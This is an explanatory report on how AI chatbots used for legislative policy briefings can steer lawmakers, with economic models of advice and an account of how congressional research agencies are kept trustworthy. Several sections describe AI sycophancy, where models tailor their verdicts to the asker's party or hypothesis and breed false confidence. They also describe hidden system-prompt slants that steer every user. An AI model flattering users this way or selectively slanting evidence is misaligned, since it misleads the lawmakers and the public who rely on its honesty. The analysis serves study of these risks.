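# Risks of lawmakers depending on AI systems for policy briefing

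## What a policy briefing does and how an AI system can steer it

A policy briefing explains an issue, the evidence and the options to a lawmaker before a decision. It can be a two-page memo, a phone call from a researcher or a long report. Lawmakers need briefings because they vote on many more subjects than they can study. A member may have to take a position on a fisheries bill and a drug-licensing bill in the same week without having worked on either subject.

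Lawmakers and their staff used to get this material from people. Now they also get it from AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer typed questions in fluent prose. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) identified at least one AI-written paragraph in over 15% of British parliamentary motions and over 9% of Swedish ones by 2026. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* describes companies and think tanks rushing to build policy-analysis tools for the US Congress. The worry is that such a tool can influence a lawmaker's judgment without the lawmaker noticing, and that an office that relies on it for long enough loses the ability to notice.

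### Who briefs lawmakers, and why time is short

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) lists the usual suppliers of briefings as staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks, all of whom filter and frame what reaches the legislator. A member's personal staff work only for that member, while committee staff serve the whole committee and tend to know its subject better. Ministries also brief legislators, since the department that drafts a bill usually writes the memorandum explaining it.

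Many legislatures also fund a nonpartisan analytic agency, a public body that researches policy or estimates its cost for all members. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions and writes reports, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes. CRS reported 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices in fiscal year 2024, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast.

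Fewer people now do this work. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Noveck (2025) put committee staff at roughly 40% below their 1980 level and in-house expertise at CRS, GAO and CBO at 45% below its mid-1970s level. Noveck cited these figures, along with the more than 81 million communications Congress receives each year, to argue for more AI in Congress. The decline is continuing at GAO, which had 3,540 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 and 3,336 in 2026, and has requested money for 3,190 in 2027. The staff who remain are often new. Co-Equal, a nonprofit that supports Congress, puts median staff tenure in 2019 at just over three years and reports that most policy staff had only one or two years' experience.

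Surveys of senior congressional staff suggest that time may be scarcer than expertise. The Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis* reports a 2016 survey in which 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand policy. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) found that 81% felt overwhelmed by their jobs, though only 138 people responded, 5% of those invited, so the exact share means little. The same respondents were much more satisfied than the previous year's with their access to nonpartisan expertise. But First Branch Forecast describes staffers who don't have time to go through the websites of CRS, GAO and the think tanks before an answer is due. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, CRS director Karen Donfried conceded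 that an answer that arrives late is of no use. Staff facing these deadlines can get an answer from a chatbot in seconds.

### How a chatbot produces a briefing

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes three stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, which teaches it the structure of language and a good deal about the world. In fine-tuning, developers train it on smaller collections to follow instructions or handle a field such as law. In alignment, they adjust it towards human preferences and safety rules, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

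The AI system a staffer uses includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and other software. When the staffer types a question, the system assembles a longer text for the model. Part of this text is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or buyer that the user normally does not see. These instructions might set a tone, rule out certain topics or require two sides to every answer. Many systems also search the web or a document collection and add the passages they find, a step called retrieval. The text also includes the question itself and whatever the staffer has mentioned about the office, the party or the purpose.

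The model continues this text one token, or word fragment, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the briefing is complete. Newer models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different briefings. What the briefing emphasises also depends on the training text, the raters' preferences, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the wording of the question. The staffer controls the wording and can usually see some of the documents, but cannot see the other influences.

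### Factual error and steering

A briefing produced with an AI system can be wrong. It may cite a report that does not exist or misstate a cost, and Fourie and colleagues call inaccuracy the most widely discussed risk of using these models in policymaking. Anyone who checks the original sources can find such errors. It is harder to detect steering, which means moving a reader's judgment by what a briefing selects, stresses or recommends. Steering can happen without anyone intending it, and even if every sentence is true.

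*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, illustrates the difference with two answers to a question about the best way to reduce urban traffic congestion. One answer recommends congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads at busy times, as the most efficient solution. It cites a 15–25% cut in peak-hour traffic, revenue for public transport and support from economists. The other recommends expanding public transport because it addresses the root cause, serves all income levels equally and reduces emissions. Helming and Marsh regard both answers as factually defensible.

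A fact-checker could find support for the 15–25% figure and pass the first answer. That check would not reveal that the answer had redefined "best" as "most efficient" without saying so, or that it left out low-paid drivers who have no bus to switch to. A committee that read only this answer would probably spend its hearing on the level of the charge. The second answer omits what new lines cost and how long they take to build, and it describes the rival policy as "taxing existing behaviour", which few supporters of road pricing would accept.

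Human briefers do all of this too, and some are paid to. But Lucau and Voicu argue that a politician can judge a human adviser by track record, affiliations and known commitments, and cannot inspect a model's training data or the aims of those who adjusted it. Readers know to discount a motorists' association's paper on road pricing, but nobody knows how much to discount a chatbot's answer. On the other hand, a staffer can ask a chatbot the same question twenty ways in an afternoon, and ask it for the case against its own recommendation. No lobbyist would tolerate that, though busy offices may not question chatbots this way either.

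### Four routes of steering

An AI briefing can steer lawmakers by leaving things out, framing the issue a certain way, adapting to the person asking, or giving everyone the same slant. Any of these can happen unintentionally, although someone could also do them on purpose.

Every briefing leaves out nearly everything, so an omission steers readers only when the missing item would have changed their minds. Fourie and colleagues note that what is absent from the training data is largely absent from a model's output. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns that training on historical text can drop minority perspectives and repeat the frames that dominated the media. Lucau and Voicu, who tested models on Romanian bills, consider a model's ignorance of local context a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Retrieval can add further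 gaps. First Branch Forecast points out that some Congressional Research Service and congressional committee reports are still not digitised, so a tool that searches Congress's own record will miss them. That gap is unintentional, but a supplier could create one deliberately by removing a critic's work from the document collection.

**Framing** means presenting the same facts so that one consideration, such as cost or fairness, dominates the reader's judgment. The traffic answers mix framing with omission, since each contains facts that the other lacks. Two briefings would differ only in framing if both gave the same charge, fall in traffic and effect on low earners, but one opened with the time saved and the other with the burden on the poor. A frame may come from the training text, where some ways of discussing a subject are much more common than others, or from how the staffer words the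 question. Helming and Marsh cite research in which small changes to a question led to large changes in framing that the user may not have intended. Someone can also frame answers deliberately with one line in a system prompt, such as an instruction to put costs to business first.

**Adaptation to the asker.** Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to fit its answer to the views or identity of the person asking. Alignment training is a likely cause, because it rewards agreement when raters prefer answers that agree with them, even if no developer intends this. In small-scale tests for AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a model drafted replies to two German political offices, one centre-left and one centre-right, and gave them opposite verdicts on which view of AI regulation the evidence supported. The two requests also stated different worries, so party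 alone may not explain the reversal, and AlgorithmWatch reports similar cases where the verdict did not reverse.

Testers usually look for sycophancy with a swap test, in which they ask a model the same question twice with one detail changed, such as the asker's party, and compare the answers. Because answers also vary by chance, they have to repeat the test many times. Some adaptation to the reader is helpful, since a member from a rural district may well want more about rural buses. It becomes a problem when the account of the evidence changes too. Staff can cause this by following ordinary advice. AlgorithmWatch found that many official guides tell users to add context to their questions, including whom the briefing is for.

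A **fixed slant** is a lean in a model's answers that stays the same whoever asks. It can come from the model's training, its instructions or the sources it retrieves. A swap test that changes only the asker's party will not find it, because both answers lean the same way. Lucau and Voicu describe slant that comes from training as neither strategic nor correctable through concern for reputation, which keeps many human advisers honest. But fixed slant is also the route best suited to deliberate steering, because a single hidden instruction can reach every user at once.

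A fixed slant can lead many offices to similar conclusions because they used the same or similar models. From outside, this convergence looks like independent agreement. If five offices each conclude that congestion pricing is the obvious answer, a committee chair would normally count five opinions, though there may be closer to one.

### From use to dependence

An AI system can steer readers only if they accept what its briefing says. One reason they might is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for problems it did not flag. Failing to look for what is missing matters more for steering, because a reader who accepts a list of three options rarely asks about a fourth. Selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, should weaken the effect of a fixed slant that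 runs against a lawmaker's convictions. It does not protect against sycophancy, because a sycophantic system gives the advice the lawmaker was already inclined to take.

An office depends on an AI tool when it can no longer check or replace the tool's work. To check a briefing, the office needs someone who knows enough to see what is missing, sources other than the tool, and time before the vote. To replace it, the office must be able to get a comparable briefing elsewhere by the same deadline. How often an office uses the tool is a poor guide to whether it can do either. An office that employs a transport specialist does not depend on a chatbot for transport policy, even if it consults one every hour. An office that has never handled a pensions bill may depend on a chatbot even if it asks about the bill only once, the night before the vote.

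Offices can drift into this state. Fourie and colleagues warn that analytical skills may weaken in people and in institutions, and that a tool switched on by default can tie an office to terms that change without notice. The best measurement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from medicine, where one study found clinicians about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. Detecting tumours is a narrow perceptual skill, so skill at policy analysis may decline more or less. Legislatures also have high turnover, and staffers who arrive after the chatbot may never learn to do the work without it. The tool itself may be withdrawn. AlgorithmWatch recounts that Redbox, the British government's in-house chatbot, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025 and was being wound down by October. Commercial products were available, so officials switched to another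 chatbot.

Steering and dependence can occur separately. An office with good staff may notice the slant in a briefing and correct for it. An office that depends on a fairly balanced tool can still be left without briefings when the tool fails. The risk is serious when an office receives a slanted briefing and has nothing to compare it with.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

AI briefings can distort lawmaking only if offices use them for substance, the briefings are slanted, the slant influences readers, and nobody catches it in time. Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions.

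| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of expert advice | When a reader should trust an adviser whose aims or knowledge differ from the reader's own | Its results hold only under its assumptions, and a model may have no aims in the usual sense |
| Record of nonpartisan agencies | Which rules and habits made briefings trustworthy, and what put them under strain | It concerns human analysts with careers and reputations |
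| Reports of actual use | Who uses AI tools, and for which tasks | Use alone does not reveal influence |
| Tests of AI models | Whether briefings omit, err, lean or change with the asker | They measure the text and leave out the reader; results age as models change |
| Experiments on people | Whether AI advice shifts judgments, and by how much | Most participants are not lawmakers, and few have staff, rivals or a week to reconsider |

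Experiments come closest to showing that AI systems can steer people's views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports many in which AI-generated text or conversation changed people's opinions, but finds little systematic evidence on how well this works outside the laboratory, where people also hear competing views. Lawmakers hear many such views, which may weaken the effect, but they also work under deadlines, which may strengthen it.

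Directly observing how congressional staff find and use information would help most, but First Branch Forecast reports that almost no one has placed researchers in congressional offices to do this. It also reports that staff are discouraged from answering surveys.

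## What the theory of expert advice predicts

Economists and political scientists have spent over forty years modelling how a decision-maker should treat advice from someone who knows more. Most of their models assume that the decision-maker is a Bayesian, who starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it correctly as evidence arrives. Lawmakers and their staff don't reason that well, especially under time pressure, but the models are still useful because a briefing that can mislead a perfect reasoner can presumably mislead them too.

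### Advisers with a known interest

Crawford and Sobel modelled the basic case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows something that a lawmaker doesn't, such as how much flood defence a region needs. The expert sends a message, and the lawmaker then picks a policy that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding. If the expert wants somewhat more spending than the lawmaker does, an exact figure won't be credible, because the lawmaker knows the expert has reason to inflate it. A vague report can still be credible. In equilibrium, the expert divides the range of possible needs into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth falls in.

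*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as advisers, gives figures for how quickly detail disappears as the gap between what the expert and the lawmaker want grows. In this example, the region's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An expert who always wants 0.01 more than the lawmaker can credibly send seven different messages. With a gap of 0.04 the number falls to four, and with a gap of 0.12 it falls to two, in effect "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The lawmaker responds to these with the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. An expert who observes a need of exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is equally far from both, so experts who observe a higher or lower need have no reason to switch messages. At a gap of 0.25, the expert can't credibly convey anything about the need.

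*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) treats a legislative committee as the expert and the full chamber as the lawmaker. In its example, an agriculture committee wants higher farm incomes than the chamber does, and only the committee knows how much farmers will earn from other sources. The committee has reason to understate those earnings, so a bill with a large subsidy is weak evidence that farmers are in trouble, while a small subsidy is better evidence that they are not. The chamber knows which way the committee leans and allows for it when reading the bill, so an adviser with an obvious interest can still be well worth hearing. By the paper's formula, a committee whose preferred outcome differs from the chamber's by 0.12 cuts the chamber's expected loss (the average squared error) from 0.083 to 0.035.

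A reader can correct for a bias only if they know its size and direction. A reader who knows that a trade body always overstates costs by £20 million can subtract that amount. If a source is equally likely to be £20 million too high or too low, the best correction is zero, and the reader's estimate will be wrong by £20 million either way.

A known bias can also make some advice more informative. Calvert (1985) found that a rational decision-maker should sometimes prefer sources that share their leaning, even if those sources are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a proposal warns against it, the warning carries information that a neutral adviser's warning would not.

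*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) presents a simple model based on Calvert's. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's public benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10, and that the lawmaker's district gains a further 2. Without advice, the lawmaker approves the project and expects to gain 2. Suppose the lawmaker then consults an enthusiast who would personally gain 6 from the project. The enthusiast recommends against it only when its public benefit is below −6, which happens a fifth of the time. In those cases, the lawmaker should expect a public benefit of about −8 and drop the project. This advice raises the lawmaker's expected gain from 2 to 3.2, compared with 3.6 for an adviser who shares the lawmaker's preferences exactly. An opponent who would personally lose 8 doesn't help this lawmaker, because the opponent objects too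 often for an objection to change the decision, and the lawmaker would approve the project even without the opponent's support.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) also makes a case for choosing an adviser who disagrees somewhat with the decision-maker. Such an adviser has more reason to look for evidence, but also more reason to withhold some of it. In the paper's model, the extra effort outweighs the withholding, at least for small disagreements. That benefit doesn't obviously carry over to an AI tool, which will search equally hard whether or not it agrees with the user.

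People discount bias less skilfully than these models assume. In experiments reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), some receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others discounted them too heavily. Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest doesn't reliably fix this. *Biased advice* reports that it can hurt laypeople, particularly when the conflict has not distorted the advice. Disclosure helped when an unbiased adviser was also available, and access to one mattered more than anything else. A warning label on a chatbot may therefore do little for an office with nobody else to ask.

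### Selection by a briefer who never lies

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can say anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a briefer could achieve by choosing what to investigate and then reporting every result honestly. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply to a briefer who wants a lawmaker to support transport schemes.

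Suppose each scheme works with probability 0.3, and the lawmaker backs a scheme if its probability of success is at least 0.5. With no briefing, the lawmaker rejects every scheme. Under full disclosure, the lawmaker backs only the schemes that work, so the briefer wins support 30% of the time. The briefer can win support more often by choosing an investigation that gives a favourable result for every scheme that works and for 3/7 of those that don't. A pilot on an unusually easy route might do this. Out of 100 schemes, the 30 that work get a favourable brief, and so do 30 of the 70 that fail. A scheme with a favourable brief has a probability of success of exactly 0.5, so the lawmaker backs all 60.

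This happens even though the lawmaker knows exactly what the briefer is doing and calculates correctly. The lawmaker also gains nothing from the selective briefs. Rejecting every scheme would have been the right decision in 70 cases out of 100. With the briefs, the lawmaker is right about 30 of the 60 schemes they back and all 40 they reject, which is also 70.

The lawmaker's knowledge of the method does limit how often the briefer can send favourable briefs. If the briefer sent them any more often, each would imply a probability below 0.5 and the lawmaker would stop acting on them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a briefer who can't commit to a method in advance never gains more than one who can. But these limits assume a reader who understands the method. If the lawmaker wrongly believed that the briefer was disclosing everything, the briefer could send 100 favourable briefs and win support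 for 100 schemes. A staffer who can't see a tool's system prompt or the documents it passed over is closer to that lawmaker's position.

A lawmaker holding a favourable brief is right at the decision threshold, so even weak independent evidence against the brief would change the decision. The example also depends on a yes-or-no choice. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician sets policy on a continuous scale, and a lobbyist does best by commissioning either a fully revealing study or none, except in one borderline case where the choice makes no difference. Selective briefing may therefore be more of a problem at a final vote than when a committee is still negotiating the level of a charge.

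### Lobbyists as a source of briefing

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, so persuasion may not be their main activity. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this pattern as a response to legislators' shortage of time and staff. A lobbyist supplies allies with research, draft speeches and intelligence about other members' positions, and the allies then do more for a cause they already supported. The help works like a matching grant, because an office must put in some of its own time to use it. If an assistant drops other work to draft an amendment with a lobbyist, the office makes more progress on that issue and less on a lower-priority one.

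An AI tool also provides this kind of subsidy, but to any member and on almost any subject. That could weaken organised interests, because a member who cares about a cause with no lobby can now get a usable first draft of an amendment. The subsidy may still be uneven. If a tool briefs well on heavily documented subjects and badly on obscure ones, offices will tend to put more effort into the well-documented ones. This can change what a legislature does without changing anyone's opinion of a bill, and checking the briefings for political slant would not detect it.

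Lawmakers can allow for a lobbyist's bias more easily than a chatbot's. Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators can usually tell what a group wants, because it has taken a public position in testimony, reports and press releases. They add that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill. A chatbot has no public position on a subject such as fisheries, and an office that catches it in an error will probably keep using it. But its supplier has no stake in most bills, whereas a lobbyist always has a client. A chatbot is therefore less likely to be biased on any given bill, but lawmakers will find it harder to allow for any bias it does have.

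Using a chatbot to check a lobbyist's advice will often be the right choice, but adding an adviser can make another adviser less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a biased adviser who knows more, or both. When the second adviser's bias falls within a certain range, the leader does better to drop the aligned adviser, because doing so keeps the better-informed one truthful. Whether chatbots make lobbyists less candid is an open question.

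Dependence on AI could also reduce committees' expertise, though more slowly. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee does the work of becoming expert only if expertise brings influence. A chamber may therefore sensibly agree to a closed rule, under which it must accept or reject the committee's bill without amending it. If members can get a passable briefing from a chatbot and use it to amend bills, the committee has less reason to learn its subject. The chamber would then have fewer people able to check the chatbot. This is an extension of the model, and nobody has observed it happening, but dependence could grow this way without any office choosing it.

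### Agreement without information

Sycophancy can mislead readers without any false statement about the policy itself. Suppose one member puts the probability that a scheme will work at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.4. Both consult the same AI tool, which they believe is an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time, but its answer only repeats the view each member already leans towards.

The first member gets a favourable answer. An adviser of the supposed quality would give that answer 80% of the time if the scheme works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the member's new probability is

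(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86.

The second member gets an unfavourable answer and moves to about 0.14 by the same reasoning. Neither has learned anything about the scheme. Their average is still 0.5, but the gap between them has grown from 0.2 to about 0.7. If both ask again and treat the reply as fresh evidence, they reach 0.96 and 0.04.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's current hypothesis and the user assumes they are a fair sample, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. This happens even if the user has no prior wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 while a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences. The rule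 was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random even-number sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour. Most participants finished in a few minutes and had nothing at stake, so the percentages won't transfer to policy work, but the mechanism could, because a staffer who asks for evidence supporting a hunch is unlikely to receive the example that refutes it.

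Accurate citations and warnings do not fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100-round conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian user who starts undecided, and counts how often the user becomes at least 99% sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to present. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but not enough. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who understands the prosecutor's strategy but still convicts more often.

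A member who knows how sycophantic a tool is can still learn from its answers. Suppose it agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 80% of the time. Agreement should raise the first member's confidence only from 0.6 to 0.69. Disagreement should lower it to 0.27, as far as disagreement from a fully independent adviser would, because sycophancy never produces disagreement. As with the enthusiast who advises against a project, the unexpected answer deserves to be taken seriously, but a tool that always agrees never gives one.

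### Nine offices and one model

Disagreement among members at least prompts debate, but convergence can reduce accuracy without prompting any. Suppose a committee chair asks nine advisers a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the nine is right about 90% of the time. This is the reasoning behind the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Nine copies of one adviser are right only 70% of the time, because they are all right or all wrong together.

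Accuracy falls back to 70% even if only five of the nine offices use the same tool and repeat its answer, because those five are a majority whatever the other four conclude. With four offices sharing a tool, it is about 75%. The chair would also misread unanimity. Nine independent advisers who all agree are almost certainly right, but nine offices repeating one tool's answer will agree even when it is wrong.

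Real offices fall somewhere between these cases. Offices that share a model can still get different answers, because they word their questions differently and the model's answers vary by chance, although chance variation adds no new research. Human advisers were never fully independent either. Nine offices might all rely on the same report from the Congressional Research Service, but the chair can usually see that they are all citing it. A good enough shared tool would be worth the loss of independence. In this example, it would have to be right about 90% of the time on the contested questions that reach a committee to match the nine separate advisers.

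### Whether an AI tool needs a goal

Crawford and Sobel's expert shades the truth because the expert wants a particular policy. It is unclear whether a language model wants anything in that sense, but much of the arithmetic above doesn't require the adviser to have a goal. The selection example gives the same result if a document collection happens to contain a favourable study for 3/7 of the schemes that fail. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot only validates whatever the user has just said, and this builds up false confidence even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything.

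People can also supply the goal. A vendor or paying client who wants a bill to pass may write a system prompt that favors it. That person is then the economists' "sender", and the model delivers the message. *Truthful AI Advisors* treats cheap talk as a better fit than Bayesian persuasion because a model answers after seeing the relevant input and can't bind itself to a disclosure rule that outsiders can verify. This seems right for the model but less so for the vendor, who can fix the instructions before any bill arrives. Even then, Bayesian persuasion fits imperfectly, because the reader in Kamenica and Gentzkow's account sees the rule and a staffer normally doesn't.

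A model's slant is easier to correct for than a lobbyist's because the model has no goal. A lobbyist who notices that an office discounts his figures can inflate them further. A model with a fixed slant does not adjust in this way. Someone has to measure the slant first, but a correction that works will then keep working until the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

### Learning a tool's bias through use

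Long experience with a tool might provide that measurement. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) consider a politician who hires a specialist without knowing how well informed the specialist is or whether the specialist favours an interest group. The politician can learn by comparing the advice with what later turns out to be true. This is feasible for a forecast of next month's unemployment rate. But a transport scheme may take years to show results, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model and the staffer who asked the question may well have left. Even then, nobody can see how the rejected alternative would have performed.

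Until results arrive, readers have to judge a source some other way. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, point out that a Bayesian who is unsure of a source's quality will rate it higher when its reports match their expectations. Suppose a staffer thinks a tool is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The staffer leans 60–40 one way on each of ten unrelated bills, and the tool agrees with all ten leanings. The staffer should now be about 82% sure the tool is excellent, even though none of the bills has had any effect yet. A purely sycophantic tool would always earn this trust, because it would agree with every leaning.

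Using the chatbot more within one office doesn't correct the mistake, because the evidence of sycophancy is in the answers that other offices receive. A human adviser who told each party what it wanted to hear would risk the two comparing notes. Two offices that use the same chatbot can compare notes more easily, since either can ask it the other's question.

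## How nonpartisan agencies were built to be trusted

Long before chatbots existed, lawmakers had to rely on advice they couldn't check. Congress responded by setting up its own agencies, with rules on who runs them, whom they serve and what they publish. These rules make reports harder to slant and help suspicious readers find any slant, though they can't guarantee that a report is right.

Congress's oldest research body began in 1914 as a reference service inside the Library of Congress. A 1946 law gave it the more ambitious job of appraising bills "without partisan bias", as Fisher (2019), a former specialist there, told Congress. In 1970, Congress enlarged it and renamed it the Congressional Research Service. GAO dates from 1921, and CBO followed in 1974, when Congress wanted budget figures that didn't come from the president's budget office. Congress created the Office of Technology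 Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, and closed it in 1995.

The British Parliament has comparable services. The House of Commons Library answers MPs' questions and publishes briefings, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, summarises scientific evidence for MPs and peers.

### Choosing and removing the head

An agency head who owes the job to one politician has a reason to please that politician. Brudnick (2024), in *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments*, compared how the heads of the surviving US agencies are appointed, and their protection from this pressure varies a good deal.

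| Agency | Who chooses the head | Term | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | The Librarian of Congress, after consulting a joint committee | None set in law | By default, the Librarian |
| CBO | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, advised by the two Budget Committees | 4 years, renewable | Either chamber, by resolution |
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends names | 15 years, not renewable | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes listed in law |
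| OTA (until 1995) | A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party | 6 years | The same board |

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, is the most secure of the agency heads once in office. The term lasts fifteen years, longer than any president can serve, and the comptroller general has no reason to seek favor for reappointment because a second term isn't allowed.

The selection process gives less protection. A 1980 law sets up a commission of congressional leaders from both parties, which must send the president at least three names for GAO chief. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how this has worked. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight candidates, and Ronald Reagan nominated one of them. After the next vacancy, in 1996, the parties couldn't agree and sent Bill Clinton separate lists. Clinton chose David Walker,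 who was on both lists and on Clinton's own, but more than two years passed before the Senate confirmed him.

In November 2026, Republican leaders skipped the commission. According to Democratic aides, committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. Rand Paul, the committee's chair, replied that Democrats had known about the matter for months and that the last commission had ended with a separate list from each party anyway. President Trump's nominee to lead GAO, Eric Ueland, is a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, part of the executive branch that GAO audits. The committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of a bundled confirmation vote.

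Presidents can influence CRS through the Library of Congress, because the president nominates the Librarian and the Librarian appoints the CRS director. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* requires the Librarian to grant CRS "complete research independence". But President Trump showed he was willing to dismiss the official who holds that duty when he fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Changing GAO, Librarian of Congress Appointments* (2026) describes later talks about giving Congress the power to appoint and remove the Librarian.

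The House passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* in June 2026. Under the text in the Congressional Record, the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders would choose the Librarian of Congress by majority vote from three names, and could remove the Librarian the same way. In a two-party Congress, those four leaders are always two Democrats and two Republicans, so a majority would need votes from both parties. The latest action LegiScan lists for the bill is its arrival in the Senate on June 9.

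In Britain, permanent officials of Parliament run the Commons Library and POST, and they keep their jobs when the government changes. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees POST.

### From a staffer's question to a CRS memo

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) promises Congress that its work will be nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and timely. An older CRS statement (2012) listed only the first four and explained what they require. For work to be authoritative, analysts must use primary sources where they can, justify their critical assumptions and double-check every statement of fact. To keep work confidential, they must not discuss one office's request with another office or anyone outside CRS.

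The 2012 statement pairs "objective" with "nonpartisan," but an analysis can be nonpartisan without being objective. If both parties believe a farm subsidy saves small farms, an analyst who repeats that belief offends neither party but may still be wrong.

Timeliness had been added to the list by June 2026, when CRS director Karen Donfried described all five values to the Committee on House Administration and conceded that there is "a tension across those values". She gave the example of an office that wants a fully cited memo on a very short deadline. CRS may call the staffer, explain that it might not finish the memo in time, and ask what the member urgently needs to know. Donfried promised that whatever CRS sends by the deadline will be accurate.

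Suppose a staffer asks on Tuesday for a fully cited memo on how congestion charges affect low-paid drivers, for a hearing the next morning. A transport analyst calls back and learns that the member mainly wants to know whether any city exempts these drivers. The analyst can answer that by evening from the cities' published rules and send the full memo the following week. Before the memo goes out, the office at the Congressional Research Service (2025) that edits and reviews over 30 kinds of product would check it for accuracy, objectivity and clarity. The staffer can then call the analyst to dispute it.

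The phone call protects the quality of the answer by narrowing the question. A chatbot given the same request will usually produce a memo of the requested length within a minute or two, whether or not it has good sources for every part. The staffer then has to find the poorly sourced parts alone, on the evening before the hearing.

Confidentiality lets a member ask a basic question, or test an idea that colleagues would hate, without embarrassment. But it also means that nobody outside the office can correct the resulting memo. According to First Branch Forecast, CRS produced about 2,500 confidential memos in fiscal 2024, compared with about 1,000 new reports and 1,700 updates to old ones. The reports offer some protection because a staffer who doubts a memo can compare it with what CRS has told all of Congress on the same subject. A 2018 law opened the reports to the public as well.

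CRS reports also carry their authors' names, and analysts answer for their work in person. *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery* (Jaroscak, 2026), for example, is a CRS analyst's June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee. Members of both parties can question such a witness and hear the same replies. If two offices raise the same doubts with a chatbot, they do so in separate, private conversations and may get different answers.

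### From a bill to a CBO cost estimate

CBO works under tighter rules than CRS because the law requires most of its output. It must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves, and it publishes about a thousand estimates a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Describes Its Cost-Estimating Process* explains that Congress may use these estimates to enforce its budget rules but doesn't have to, and that the Budget Committees are responsible for enforcement.

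If a committee were drafting a bill to give a transit pass worth $600 a year to each of 2 million low-paid commuters who ask for one, its staff would probably contact the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) before they finished the draft. CBO's analysts give committees preliminary figures for several versions of a proposal (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). CBO keeps those figures and the committee's identity confidential until the proposal becomes public. Once a bill's text is public, CBO gives preliminary information to anyone who asks.

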